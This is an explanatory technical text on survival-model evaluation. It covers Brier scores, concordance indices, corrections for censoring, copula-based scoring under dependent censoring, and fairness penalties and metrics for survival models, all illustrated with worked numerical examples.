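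The model that predicts 75% and 45% is wrong by five percentage points for every patient, but it scores better than the perfectly calibrated model that predicts 60% for everyone. A lower Brier score therefore does not necessarily mean better calibration, as Rufibach pointed out in 2010 for predictions of yes-or-no outcomes. Researchers have to measure calibration separately, for example by comparing predicted and observed survival at several dates.

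Uncertainty is by far the largest part in all four rows. It depends on how common the event is, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the people survive. If only 5% die, predicting 95% survival for everyone, without using the features, scores 0.0475, so a score of 0.05 would be worse than that. In a population where half die, 0.05 would be excellent. This also makes it harder to compare scores between groups with different event rates.

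The integrated Brier score and C-td can rank models quite differently. Rindt and colleagues trained their neural network, SuMo-net, with many settings on five data sets and ranked the resulting models by several scores. The rank correlation between the integrated Brier score and C-td was only 0.22, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between the integrated Brier score and the log-likelihood, which also scores the predicted probabilities, was 0.69.

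### Scaling against a simple forecast

Lillelund and colleagues rank the integrated Brier score sixth of seven measures for ease of interpretation. A common remedy is to compare it with the score of the Kaplan–Meier forecast:

scaled score = 1 − IBS of the model / IBS of the Kaplan–Meier forecast

A scaled score of 1 means the model's predictions are perfect, and 0 means the model is no better than the simple forecast, which ignores everyone's features. A negative score means the model is worse than that forecast. The same formula works at a single date. For the five patients at 3.5 years, the model's scaled score is 0.19, and the faulty version's is −0.16.

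*Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (2022) calls this kind of measure a Brier skill score and describes it as the usual choice for comparing models. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) reports a similar ratio, which compares a decision tree with a tree that has no splits and so gives everyone the same survival curve.

Scaling can change how good a result looks. Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024), in *Survival Models*, report integrated Brier scores for the Kaplan–Meier forecast, for DeepHit and for SurvivalBoost, their own model, which combines many small decision trees. From these we can calculate the scaled scores:

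| Data set | Kaplan–Meier | DeepHit | SurvivalBoost | DeepHit, scaled | SurvivalBoost, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC (breast cancer) | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill hospital patients) | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.181 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| KKBOX (customers who cancel a subscription) | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

DeepHit scores 0.207 on the hospital data, almost exactly the same as the Kaplan–Meier forecast. SurvivalBoost has a lower score on the breast cancer data (0.168) than on the hospital data (0.181), but it improves more on the Kaplan–Meier forecast for the hospital patients.

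The scaled score removes the effect of time units and much of the effect of the event rate, but it still depends on the range of dates and on how predictable the events are. SurvivalBoost's 0.51 on the subscription data doesn't mean that it is a better model there than on the cancer data, because the recorded features may predict cancellations better than deaths.

### Is the weighted score proper?

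The proof that the Brier score is proper assumed no censoring. Researchers disagree about whether Graf's weighted version is proper too, partly because they have studied different weights. Some used weights based on a single curve G(t) for everyone, and others used a curve G(t|x) that depends on each person's features.

Gerds and Schumacher showed in 2006 that if the model for censoring is correct, the weighted score is a consistent estimate of the true mean squared error, meaning that with enough data it approaches the value we would get if nobody were censored. Their result covers both independent and random censoring.

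Most software, however, uses the single Kaplan–Meier curve. Rindt and colleagues found that this version of the score is proper if censoring is unrelated to the features and the curve is estimated perfectly, but may not be otherwise. If people with certain features leave the study more often than average, the single curve gives their survivors too little weight, so a model can score better by predicting too little survival for them. In a simulation of this kind, a false model scored better than the true one at time 4 (0.204 against 0.220). Its integrated score was also slightly better (0.031 against 0.032). Chen also warns that the score may not be proper when censoring depends on the features.

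Using G(t|x) instead can solve this problem. Alberge and colleagues prove that a logarithmic score weighted in this way is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities get the best expected score. They extend the argument to the Brier score. Their proof requires independent censoring and the true values of G(t|x). Jonkers and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Graf's score under the same conditions, for dates up to the end of follow-up. If a study follows nobody for more than two years, no score based on its data can be used to check a five-year prediction.

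Nobody knows the true G(t|x) in real data. Rindt and colleagues point out that an analyst would need a second regression model for censoring and a way to evaluate that model. Even Alberge and colleagues went back to Kaplan–Meier weights when they tested their models on the records of 470,000 breast cancer patients.

The weights must also not come from the model being evaluated. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, proposes a different censored Brier score, which divides a censored person's unknown outcome into shares for several time intervals. It is proper if the shares are correct, but calculating them requires the true distribution of event times. Jonkers and colleagues tested the score with shares calculated from each model's own predictions. In one simulation, which compared the true model with four wrong models designed to exploit this weakness, the true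 model ranked last with these shares and first with the correct ones.

### A disputed claim about people who never have the event

Zobolas and colleagues agree that Graf's score is proper under random censoring if everyone eventually experiences the event or is censored. But they argue that it is improper if some people would never experience the event or be censored, even when analysts know the censoring curve exactly. According to their formula, the score then rewards models that predict too little survival.

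The argument in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* seems to depend on leaving some survivors out of the calculation. Suppose a study follows 100 patients for five years and nobody drops out. By 3.5 years 40 have died, and 10 more die before the study ends, leaving 50 alive. Graf's score at 3.5 years counts all 60 survivors as alive, so the best single survival probability to predict for everyone is 0.6, which is correct. The paper's formula averages only over people who have the event or are censored at some finite time. If the 50 patients alive at the end count as neither, only 10 of the 60 survivors remain, and the best prediction falls to 10 out of 50, or 0.2. A real data set would record those 50 as censored at year 5, and Graf's score would include them. The example agrees with the result of Jonkers and colleagues, which doesn't require everyone to have the event eventually.

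Zobolas and colleagues also offer evidence from simulations, in which they ended follow-up at the date by which 80% of people had the event and evaluated the score at the 90th percentile of the observed times. Wrong models scored significantly better than the true one in 6.35% of the simulations, even with 10,000 people in each data set. The choice of evaluation time may instead explain this result. If more than a tenth of people are still under observation when follow-up ends, the 90th percentile is the end date. Nobody has an observed time later than that, so Graf's formula counts no survivors. Evaluating the score at an earlier time would avoid the problem under either explanation.

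### How well the score separates models

Even a proper score can favour a wrong model on a particular test set. To study how often this happens, Zobolas and colleagues simulated patients whose survival curves cross, fitted nine models of varying quality to 1,000 of them, and evaluated the models on 100 test sets of 1,000 patients each. About 24% of patients were censored in one version of the experiment and 64% in the other.

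The Brier score at a single date separated the models poorly, especially with heavy censoring. The integrated score generally rose as the predicted curves moved further from the true ones, but the scores of models of similar quality overlapped, and some models close to the true curves occasionally scored better than the true curves did. These reversals became more common and larger when the test set had fewer than 100 people.

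The log-likelihood separated the models more clearly. But it is harder to use because it needs the predicted probability density of the event time, and many survival models give only a stepped curve. Analysts then have to estimate the density from the curve, and the result depends on the time grid. When Zobolas and colleagues reduced the grid from 758 dates to 16, the log-likelihood loss of a random survival forest fell from 3.07 to 2.50, although the forest had not changed. The models' ranking stayed largely the same.

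## How far does censoring distort the two scores?

Harrell's index leaves out pairs of people when censoring hides which of them had the event first, and this changes what the index measures. The weighted Brier score gives the weight of censored people to those still being followed, which works only if the people who stayed in the study resemble those who left.

### Why the concordance index depends on follow-up

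If people leave the study at random, a pair whose first event comes at time t is comparable with probability G(t)², because both people must still be under observation then. The concordance index therefore excludes pairs with late first events more often than pairs with early ones.

Suppose a model correctly ranks 80% of the pairs whose first event comes in year 1 and 60% of the pairs whose first event comes later. If each kind makes up half of all pairs, the model's true C-index is 0.70. Three studies of the same population would still report three different values:

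| Follow-up | Late pairs that remain | Harrell's C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays until the event | all | 0.70 |
| Half leave at random at the end of year 1 | a quarter | 0.76 |
| The study stops at the end of year 1 | none | 0.80 |

Recruiting more patients would not make the three studies' scores agree, because each score would only get closer to its own large-sample value. Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009) point out in *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy Of Risk Prediction Procedures* that the value Harrell's index approaches in large samples depends on the study's pattern of censoring. Antolini's C-td has the same problem because it counts the same comparable pairs and weights them equally. The distortion is large only if a model ranks early and late pairs with different accuracy. A model that ranked 70% of the early pairs and 70% of the late pairs correctly would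 score 0.70 in all three studies.

### Uno's correction

Uno and colleagues (2011) weight each comparable pair to make up for similar pairs lost to censoring. If the first event in a pair comes at time t, the weight is 1/G(t)². G(t) is squared because both people had to remain under observation. The corrected index is the total weight of the correctly ranked pairs divided by the total weight of all comparable pairs.

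For the five invented patients, G is 1 until B leaves at year 2 and 3/4 after that.

| Patient who died first | Comparable pairs | Ranked correctly | Weight of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C, year 3 | 2 | 1 | 16/9 |
| D, year 4 | 1 | 1 | 16/9 |

The correctly ranked pairs have a total weight of 4 + 2 × 16/9 = 7.56 and all comparable pairs have a total weight of 4 + 3 × 16/9 = 9.33, so the index falls from 0.857 to 0.810. It falls because the model's only mistake is ranking D as riskier than C, and C died after B had left, so that pair has a weight of 16/9 instead of 1.

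In the study that lost half its patients after year 1, each late pair gets a weight of 4, and the index returns to 0.70. Weighting can't correct the index in the study that stopped after year 1, because that study has no late pairs. Uno and colleagues therefore count only pairs whose first event comes before a cut-off time τ, set early enough that some people are still under observation after it. Results from two studies can be compared only if both use the same τ.

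Correcting the concordance index for censoring can make little difference in practice. Uno and colleagues applied the correction to data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. Of the 3,087 participants they included, 377 had a cardiovascular event. Harrell's index was 0.75, and the corrected index was very similar with cut-offs of 8, 10 and 12 years. Most participants were followed for 10 to 13 years, so few pairs were missing before those cut-offs. With a cut-off of 14 years, the corrected index had a markedly larger standard error.

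### What the weights assume

Uno and colleagues assume that the censoring time is unrelated to both the event time and the features. The Brier score requires the same assumption when its weights come from a single Kaplan–Meier curve.

Suppose a study has 100 patients with high-grade tumours and 100 with low-grade ones, and half of the high-grade patients leave before anyone has died. Three quarters of the patients remain, so a single censoring curve for the whole study gives each remaining patient a weight of 4/3. The 50 remaining high-grade patients then count as about 67, and the 100 low-grade patients as about 133. If the model predicts less accurately for high-grade patients than for low-grade ones, the score will look too good.

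When the censoring curve G(t|x) depends on the features, high-grade patients get a weight of 2 and low-grade patients a weight of 1, which restores both groups to 100. Uno's index then weights each pair by 1 divided by the product of the two people's own probabilities of remaining uncensored.

These weights are still wrong if the analyst's model of censoring leaves out tumour grade or gives it the wrong form. Lillelund and colleagues add that nobody can estimate such weights consistently in practice without further modelling assumptions. If the high-grade patients who left were sicker than those who stayed, in ways nobody recorded, doubling the weight of those who stayed gives the right number of patients but too few deaths.

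### Large weights late in follow-up

Large weights late in follow-up affect Uno's index more than the Brier score, because the index squares the probability of remaining:

| Probability of remaining uncensored | Weight of a person in the Brier score | Weight of a pair in Uno's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 400 |

Uno and colleagues also analysed data from 295 breast cancer patients, of whom only 19 were still under observation at year 15. With the cut-off at year 15, the confidence interval for the corrected index was much wider than the one for Harrell's index. Harrell's index estimates a quantity that depends on the study's censoring, so its narrower interval is not a reason to prefer it.

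Weights that depend on features can grow even faster, because a flexible model may give some people almost no chance of remaining uncensored. Analysts sometimes cap the weights. A cap of 100, for example, treats any probability below 0.01 as 0.01. This keeps one person from dominating the score, but it brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove. The choice of cap can also change which model scores best, as it did in a study of customers of the music service KKBox.

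### When the study's end date causes the censoring

Kvamme and Borgan (2019) show in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* that censoring from a planned end date can distort the weighted Brier score, even though the date has nothing to do with anyone's health or habits. They call censoring *administrative* when researchers know everyone's censoring time, including that of people who had the event earlier. For KKBox, every customer's follow-up ended on 29 January 2017, so the date of their first subscription determined their censoring time.

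Kvamme and Borgan compared two neural networks that predicted how long customers would keep subscribing. One accounted for censoring. The other was a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each date, trained without the customers censored before that date. Those customers were all still subscribed when censored, so excluding them makes the classifiers predict too many cancellations, and the error should grow over time. With Kaplan–Meier weights, however, the classifiers had better Brier scores than the other model at later dates. With weights estimated by a neural network and capped at a high value, the classifiers had worse scores at most dates but still had better ones at the latest dates.

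For example, suppose 100 customers joined exactly two years before the end date, and 30 of them cancelled within those two years. The score for year-3 predictions counts those 30 as cancellations and gives the other 70 no weight, because they are censored before year 3. If the features reveal when a customer joined, a model gets the best score by predicting that all 100 will have cancelled by year 3, regardless of how many actually stay.

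In an extreme simulation, Kvamme and Borgan gave classifiers the censoring time as a feature. The predicted curves followed the true survival curve up to that time and then fell to zero. These predictions scored better than the true curve on the Brier score weighted by either Kaplan–Meier estimates or the known censoring times, but worse on data without censoring. In more realistic simulations, the classifiers had better weighted scores than the better survival model when the censoring times were easy to work out from the features, but not when they were hard to work out. Kvamme and Borgan think the problem mainly affects flexible methods such as neural networks and is unlikely to arise with classical statistical models.

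They propose an *administrative Brier score*, which at each date t counts only people whose censoring time is t or later:

BS_A(t) = average of ( 1{Tᵢ > t} − S(t|xᵢ) )² over everyone with Cᵢ ≥ t

At year 3, the score would exclude all 100 customers, including the 30 who cancelled. It needs no weights, and the true survival curve gets the best expected score. On the KKBox data, it ranked the classifiers below the other network. But researchers must know when each person's observation would have ended, and they rarely know this if people can also drop out. At late dates, the score also covers only people who joined early, and customers who joined later may behave differently.

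### How researchers handle censoring

In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lillelund and colleagues argue that much of the field evaluates its models incorrectly. They checked whether each of the 92 papers in their review used scores that fit its aims, and whether it stated, justified or corrected for its assumption about censoring. A count of the verdicts in their table shows that 26 papers passed both checks, 32 passed one and 34 passed neither, so about 72% failed at least one. Most of the papers that passed one check used suitable scores but did not address their assumption about censoring. Harrell's index appeared in 62 papers, Antolini's in 13 and Uno's in only 7.

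These verdicts involve judgement. Nine of the papers have Lillelund or Qi, who both co-wrote the review, as first author. Seven of those nine passed on both questions, compared with 19 of the other 83. The higher pass rate may reflect greater care in those papers, a more generous reading of them, or both. The search also concentrated on machine learning and biomedical venues, so the review's results don't describe survival analysis as a whole.

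Two of the 92 papers train fair survival models. Hu and Chen passed both questions. Do and colleagues (2023) passed only the first, because they did not correct Harrell's index or the Brier score for censoring. But Hu and Chen used C-td alongside a weighted Brier score, and the review faults another paper for using C-td, which it says is biased even under random censoring. So a paper can pass even though censoring may have distorted one of its reported scores.

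Lillelund and colleagues want a score to be proper, easy to interpret, independent of a model's inner workings, sensitive to miscalibration and robust to censoring. Uno's index and the integrated Brier score are only partly robust to censoring, and Harrell's and Antolini's indices are not robust to it at all. Lillelund and colleagues also want the model and the score to rest on the same assumption about censoring. The evaluation of HACSurv, a 2025 model for dependent censoring, broke this rule. It used C-td and an integrated Brier score with Kaplan–Meier weights, although HACSurv's developers acknowledged that the Brier score might be unreliable under dependent censoring.

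To measure this distortion, the position paper simulated 10,000 people with ten features each and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Censoring was random, independent or dependent. Kendall's τ, which is unrelated to Uno's cut-off, measures the strength of dependence. Kendall's τ is 0 when event times and censoring times are unrelated and 1 when ranking people by either time gives the same order. At 0.75, the highest value in the simulation, the person with the later event also has the later censoring time in 87.5% of pairs.

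Lillelund and colleagues trained a Cox model on the censored data and then scored it against the true event times, which are known in a simulation:

| Censoring | True C-index | True integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.634 | 0.090 |
| Dependent, strongest | 0.609 | 0.245 |

These two scores are calculated without censoring, so they measure how much worse the model itself became. Its ranking was barely worse, but its probabilities became about as inaccurate as predicting 0.5 for everyone, which scores 0.25. This is probably because dependent censoring hid many early deaths, so the model overestimated survival for almost everyone but kept them in nearly the same order.

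Calculating the scores from censored data adds a second error. In the simulation, the common unweighted scores differed from the true values even under random censoring, and the usual scores became more misleading as censoring moved further from random. *Copula-Based Deep Survival Models for Dependent Censoring* (Foomani, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) isolated this error by scoring the true model, which is not learned from data. The true model's concordance and Brier scores on censored data still moved away from their values on complete data as the dependence between event and censoring times grew.

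Lillelund and colleagues recommend choosing the main score to suit the study's purpose and stating the censoring assumption behind it. They advise using weights that depend on the features when censoring does, and they ask for sensitivity checks when nobody can defend the assumption.

### A Brier score for dependent censoring

*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) replaces the usual weights with an explicit assumption about how event times and censoring times are related. This assumption is a *copula*, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. The paper uses the Clayton and Frank families, in which a single number sets the strength of the relation. Given a copula, the copula-graphic estimator produces a survival curve for the whole population. If the copula assumes no relation, the result is the Kaplan–Meier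 curve.

We can apply this estimator to the earlier example of 100 patients, 40 of whom moved away after the first year. With a Clayton copula, estimated two-year survival depends on the assumed strength of dependence:

| Assumed Kendall's τ | Estimated two-year survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 31% |

As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches 30%, the lowest figure that the data allow.

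The new score uses this curve to estimate when each censored person would have had the event. For someone censored at time c, the estimate is the average event time of people who survive past c:

c + (area under the survival curve after c) / S(c)

The person then counts as alive before the estimated time and dead after it, with a weight of 1 − S(c). People with observed events have a weight of 1. The weight is smallest for people censored early, because we know little about them.

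Suppose we assume no dependence and cut the survival curve off at year 5. The curve is at 0.8 when patient B leaves at year 2, and the area under it from year 2 to year 5 is 1.6, so B's estimated time of death is 2 + 1.6/0.8 = 4 years. B therefore counts as alive at 3.5 years, with a weight of 0.2. The Brier score is then 0.208, close to the 0.203 from Graf's formula.

To test the score, Lillelund and colleagues started from 12 real data sets. They generated new event and censoring times from Cox models fitted to the real ones, and created dependent censoring by withholding some of the features. They then compared each score with the true integrated Brier score:

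| Score | Average error, all original features | Average error, a random quarter of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted, Kaplan–Meier | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Weighted, Cox model of censoring | 0.100 | 0.116 |
| Copula-based, without the weights for early censoring | 0.097 | 0.105 |
| Copula-based, with those weights | 0.089 | 0.096 |

Across all the ways of selecting features, the full method reduced the error by 12–16%. The copula accounts for only part of that reduction, since the version without the extra weights reduced the error by 4–8%. The remaining error, about 0.09, is much larger than many differences between competing models, such as the 0.003 between DeepHit and SurvivalBoost on the breast cancer data.

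The method also assumes a particular family and strength for the copula, and nobody can check this assumption from the data. Lillelund and colleagues choose both by how well they fit the data, but the fit relies on further assumptions about the shapes of the two distributions. They call the chosen copula a working approximation and recommend repeating the evaluation with other plausible families and strengths. In their simulations, the new score was usually closer to the truth than the weighted score, even with the wrong copula, but it was slightly too high with the right one.

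### Does the bias cancel when two models are compared?

In the position paper, Lillelund and colleagues argue that censoring may distort two models' scores unequally even when both are tested on the same data, especially if the models make different assumptions about censoring. They are replying to researchers who defend the usual scores on the grounds that a comparison needs only the difference between two models, and that censoring distorts both scores equally, so the better model still scores better. Lillelund and colleagues also argue that using familiar scores only spreads a shared error through the literature, and that the lack of a better score does not justify a strong claim.

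The comparison can fail. Suppose all 40 patients who moved away died within the year, so true two-year survival is 30%. One model assumes independent censoring and predicts 60% for everyone, while another allows for dependence and correctly predicts 30%.

| Prediction for everyone | Weighted Brier score | True Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The weighted score ranks the wrong model first because its weights also imply that 60% survived. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' predicted survival probabilities, q is the true probability and q* is the one implied by the weights, the difference between the two scores is wrong by 2(p₁ − p₂)(q − q*). This error is zero if the models predict the same survival. When predictions vary from patient to patient, the errors still cancel out if the models have the same average prediction and censoring shifts the apparent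 survival of every kind of patient by the same amount.

Harrell's index can give the worse model a higher score even under random censoring. The model that ranked 80% of early pairs and 60% of late pairs correctly had a true C-index of 0.70, while a rival that ranks 70% and 72% correctly has one of 0.71. If half the patients leave after year 1, the first model scores 0.76 and the rival 0.70. Uno's weights would restore the right order here, but they may not do so under dependent censoring.

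Lillelund and colleagues' experiment on 12 data sets gives some support for the usual scores. They checked how often each score identified at least two of the three truly best models out of five. When their results are added up, the Brier score with Kaplan–Meier weights did so in 448 of 480 trials (93%), and the full copula-based score in 382 (80%). Guessing would do so in 70%. A score can be closer to the truth on average and still be worse at choosing between models. But all five models were standard ones that assume independent censoring, so the experiment didn't test the case in which the bias is least likely to cancel out.

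An ordinary model and a version of it trained to be fair usually share an assumption about censoring, which makes the bias from censoring more likely to cancel when their scores are compared. But the bias may remain if the fairness penalty changes predictions more for some groups than for others and censoring also differs between those groups.

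## How is unfairness in a survival model measured and penalised?

Medicaid, a US public healthcare programme, has limited places for services such as long-term care at home. On 1 October 2019, Maryland's health department began using an AI system that ranks people on a waiting list for these services by how soon it predicts they will enter a nursing home. With this list in mind, Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*, proposed three measures of unfairness for survival models and a way to reduce each during training.

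### Adding a penalty to the training loss

Developers normally train a model by looking for the parameters θ that give the smallest loss L(θ), a measure of how badly the model fits the training data. With fairness regularisation, they minimise a sum instead:

L(θ) + λ · F(θ)

F(θ) measures unfairness, and its best possible value is 0. The developer chooses the number λ, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary model. A larger λ puts more weight on lowering F, even if the model then fits the data less well.

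Suppose there are two groups of equal size. People in group 1 have the event after 10 years on average and people in group 2 after 3.33 years, so their hazards are 0.1 and 0.3 per year. A simple model predicts one constant hazard for each group. Its loss is the average negative log-likelihood, nobody is censored, and the penalty is the distance between a group's predicted hazard and the average of the two. The best predictions are then:

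| λ | Hazard, group 1 | Hazard, group 2 | Average time, group 1 (years) | Average time, group 2 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.231 | 9 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 8 | 5.33 |
| 3.33 or more | 0.150 | 0.150 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Each one-unit increase in λ lowers the prediction for group 1 by one year and raises the prediction for group 2 by one year, until the two predictions are equal.

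The same λ can have a weak effect with one penalty and a strong effect with another. Hu and Chen tried values of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 for most of the penalties they tested. But Keya and colleagues' individual penalty is a sum over all pairs of people, so doubling the training data roughly quadruples it but only doubles the loss. Other researchers divide by the number of pairs to avoid this.

### Penalties that compare only predictions

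Keya and colleagues defined their measures for Cox models. The measures omit the baseline hazard and use the relative hazard r(x) = exp(f(x)), where f(x) is the risk score.

*Individual fairness* means that similar people get similar predictions:

F_I = Σ max(0, |r(xᵢ) − r(xⱼ)| − D(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs of people

D is a distance between two people's features. A pair adds to the penalty only if their predictions are further apart than their features.

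*Group fairness* means that groups get similar predictions on average:

F_G = the largest value, over all groups a, of | average r in a − average r overall |

*Intersectional fairness* applies a similar idea to combinations of sensitive attributes, such as women over 65:

F_∩ = the largest value, over all pairs of subgroups s and s′, of | log(average r in s / average r in s′) |

Group fairness can hide differences between subgroups. Suppose four subgroups of equal size have these average relative hazards:

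| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or younger | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Over 65 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

F_G is 0 for both age and gender, but F_∩ is log 3, or 1.10. The reverse cannot happen, because Keya and colleagues show that a given level of intersectional fairness guarantees at least the same level for each attribute on its own.

None of the three formulas contains an event time or an event indicator, so a developer can include people who are still on the waiting list, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. But for the same reason, the penalty treats a justified difference in predictions like an unjustified one. If group 2 in the first example consists of older patients, the ordinary model is exactly right. With λ at 3.33, the model predicts that older patients will stay out of a nursing home for twice as long as they do, and some of them would lose their place near the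 top of the list. Hu and Chen consider this a major limitation.

F_I and F_G also depend on the scale of the risk scores. Hu and Chen point out that a developer can make a Cox model look fairer by shrinking all its parameters by the same factor. Shrinking them leaves the ranking and the C-index unchanged but changes the integrated Brier score.

Dropping the baseline hazard creates another loophole. If we divide everyone's relative hazard by 10 and multiply the baseline hazard by 10, each person's prediction stays the same but F_G falls to a tenth of its value. The usual Cox loss also stays the same, since it depends only on differences between risk scores. A Cox model whose neural network has a constant term in its output could therefore reduce its penalty during training without becoming fairer. F_∩ is a ratio, so this rescaling does not affect it.

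Rahman and Purushotham (2022), in *Fair and Interpretable Models for Survival Analysis*, close this loophole by replacing the relative hazard with the predicted survival probability S(t|x). Their versions of F_I and F_G also work for models without the Cox form. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) still bases its penalty on average predictions. It averages the survival version of F_G over time and uses it to adjust a model that has already been trained. In *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization*, Do and colleagues set a stricter target by training a model so that its predicted times contain as little information as possible about the sensitive attribute. This requires the distributions of predicted times to be similar across groups, not only their averages.

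### F_CI and F_CG

Rahman and Purushotham also wanted to address unfairness that comes from censoring. In US cancer records, they found that an ordinary model predicted similar survival curves for different racial groups when nobody was censored. When they artificially censored some people in one group, the predictions changed significantly. They therefore compare censored people with similar people whose events were observed:

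F_CI(t) = 1/(N_c · N_u) · Σ max(0, |S(t|xᵢ) − S(t|xⱼ)| − γ · D(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here N_c and N_u are the numbers of censored and uncensored people. The sum covers each pair of a censored person i and an uncensored person j where i was censored at or before the time of j's event. The constant γ converts distances between features into differences in probability.

Among the five invented patients, B and E are censored and A, C and D are not, which makes six pairs of one censored and one uncensored patient. Only B–C and B–D count, because in the other four pairs the death came before the censored patient left. At 3.5 years the predicted survival probabilities are 0.5 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.4 for D, so B's probability differs from C's and D's by 0.1. If B is at a distance of 1 from both C and D, and γ is 0.01, each pair contributes 0.1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.09, and F_CI is (0.09 + 0.09)/6 = 0.03.

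The group version, F_CG, uses the same formula but counts only pairs in which both people belong to the same group. If B and C are women and D is a man, only B–C counts, and F_CG is 0.09/6 = 0.015. F_CG cannot exceed F_CI because it sums fewer pairs and divides by the same number.

Despite its name, F_CG does not compare groups. A model that gives every woman a 90% chance of survival and every man a 50% chance scores a perfect 0. F_CG also leaves out pairs, included in F_CI, that match a censored person in one group with a similar uncensored person in another. If censoring leads a model to overestimate survival for the first group, these pairs are the most likely to reveal it.

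Both metrics use outcomes only to choose the pairs, and then compare the two predictions in each pair with each other. Changing the predictions for A and E to any values, however wrong, would leave F_CI at 0.03.

The baseline hazard does enter both metrics, because a Cox model needs it to calculate survival probabilities. Suppose one patient's hazard is twice another's. The difference between their survival probabilities depends on how much baseline hazard has built up by time t:

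| Baseline hazard added up to time t | Survival, lower-risk patient | Survival, higher-risk patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

A model that wrongly predicts almost certain survival, or almost certain death, for everyone therefore scores close to 0 on both metrics. The choice of date matters for the same reason. Hu and Chen average the scores at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the observed times.

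### Why a score of exactly 0 may mean little

A larger γ allows a larger difference between two people's predictions before the pair counts as unfair. For the five patients, F_CI changes as follows:

| γ | F_CI at 3.5 years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 or more | 0 |

The predictions are the same in every row. Hu and Chen set γ to 0.01, and some of their models scored exactly 0. When they lowered γ, the scores were no longer exactly 0.

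The difference in survival probability that γ allows also depends on the distance measure. With 14 unrelated features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two randomly chosen people are typically about 5 units apart in Euclidean distance. A γ of 0.01 then allows their survival probabilities to differ by about 5 percentage points. Cosine distance, which Rahman and Purushotham give as an example, never exceeds 2, so the same γ allows at most 2 points. F_CI scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same γ, distance measure and features.

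*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. The penalty is the average squared difference. The individual differences show who has an unusual prediction, whereas a penalty on pairs shows only which pairs differ. A person's difference can be 0 even when similar people get different predictions, as when someone predicted 0.5 has two equally close neighbours predicted 0.2 and 0.8. It is also 0 for anyone with no similar people in the data, so Zhao and Ng report how many people have at least one neighbour.

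### Concordance imparity

Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, compare how accurately a model ranks the members of different groups. For each group g they calculate a *concordance fraction*, CF(g). They take each member of the group in turn, form every comparable pair between that person and anyone else in the data, and calculate the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly. Concordance imparity is the largest difference between any two groups:

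concordance imparity = the largest value, over all groups g and g′, of | CF(g) − CF(g′) |

A pair with tied predictions counts as half, unless both people have the event at the same time. In that case, the pair counts fully if the predictions are tied and half if they are not.

The other person in a pair can belong to any group. Zhang and Weiss (2023) state this in *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty*, and their algorithm and the one in Hu and Chen's appendix both count pairs this way. Zhang and Weiss also give a formula for the concordance fraction, but it leaves out which person had the event first, so the algorithm is the better guide.

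For the five patients, the counts are:

| Patient | Comparable pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 3 |

The model misorders only one pair, C and D. A misordered pair counts once against each member's group, so it counts twice against a group that contains both members. If C and D form one group and A, B and E the other, the concordance fractions are 4/6 and 8/8, and concordance imparity is 0.333. If A and C form one group and B, D and E the other, both fractions are 6/7 and concordance imparity is 0.

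If C and D were one group and only pairs within the same group were scored, the model would rank no pairs correctly in that group and all pairs correctly in the other. The difference between the groups would then be 1 instead of 0.333. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) introduces a group-conditional concordance index, xCI, that separates within-group pairs from cross-group pairs.

Unlike Keya and colleagues' measures, concordance imparity uses real outcomes. Like the C-index, it compares these outcomes only with the order of the predictions, so a Cox model's baseline hazard and the scale of its risk scores don't affect it.

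Zhang and Weiss also use concordance imparity to train a random survival forest, in which each decision tree repeatedly splits people into two branches. An ordinary forest uses the split that best separates people with early events from people with late ones. Their forest uses the split with the highest value of log(separation) − log(concordance imparity), so halving the imparity raises the value as much as doubling the separation. There is no λ to tune, so the developer cannot change how the two are weighted. If a split has an imparity of exactly 0, its value is infinite, so it is chosen even if it hardly separates people.

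### Calibration in each group

Concordance imparity does not measure whether predicted survival probabilities are accurate, so Zhang and Weiss add a check called *fair calibration*. For each group, they sort people by predicted survival at a chosen date and divide them into tenths. They use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test to compare the average prediction in each tenth with a Kaplan–Meier estimate of actual survival. A model passes if the test finds no significant error in any group.

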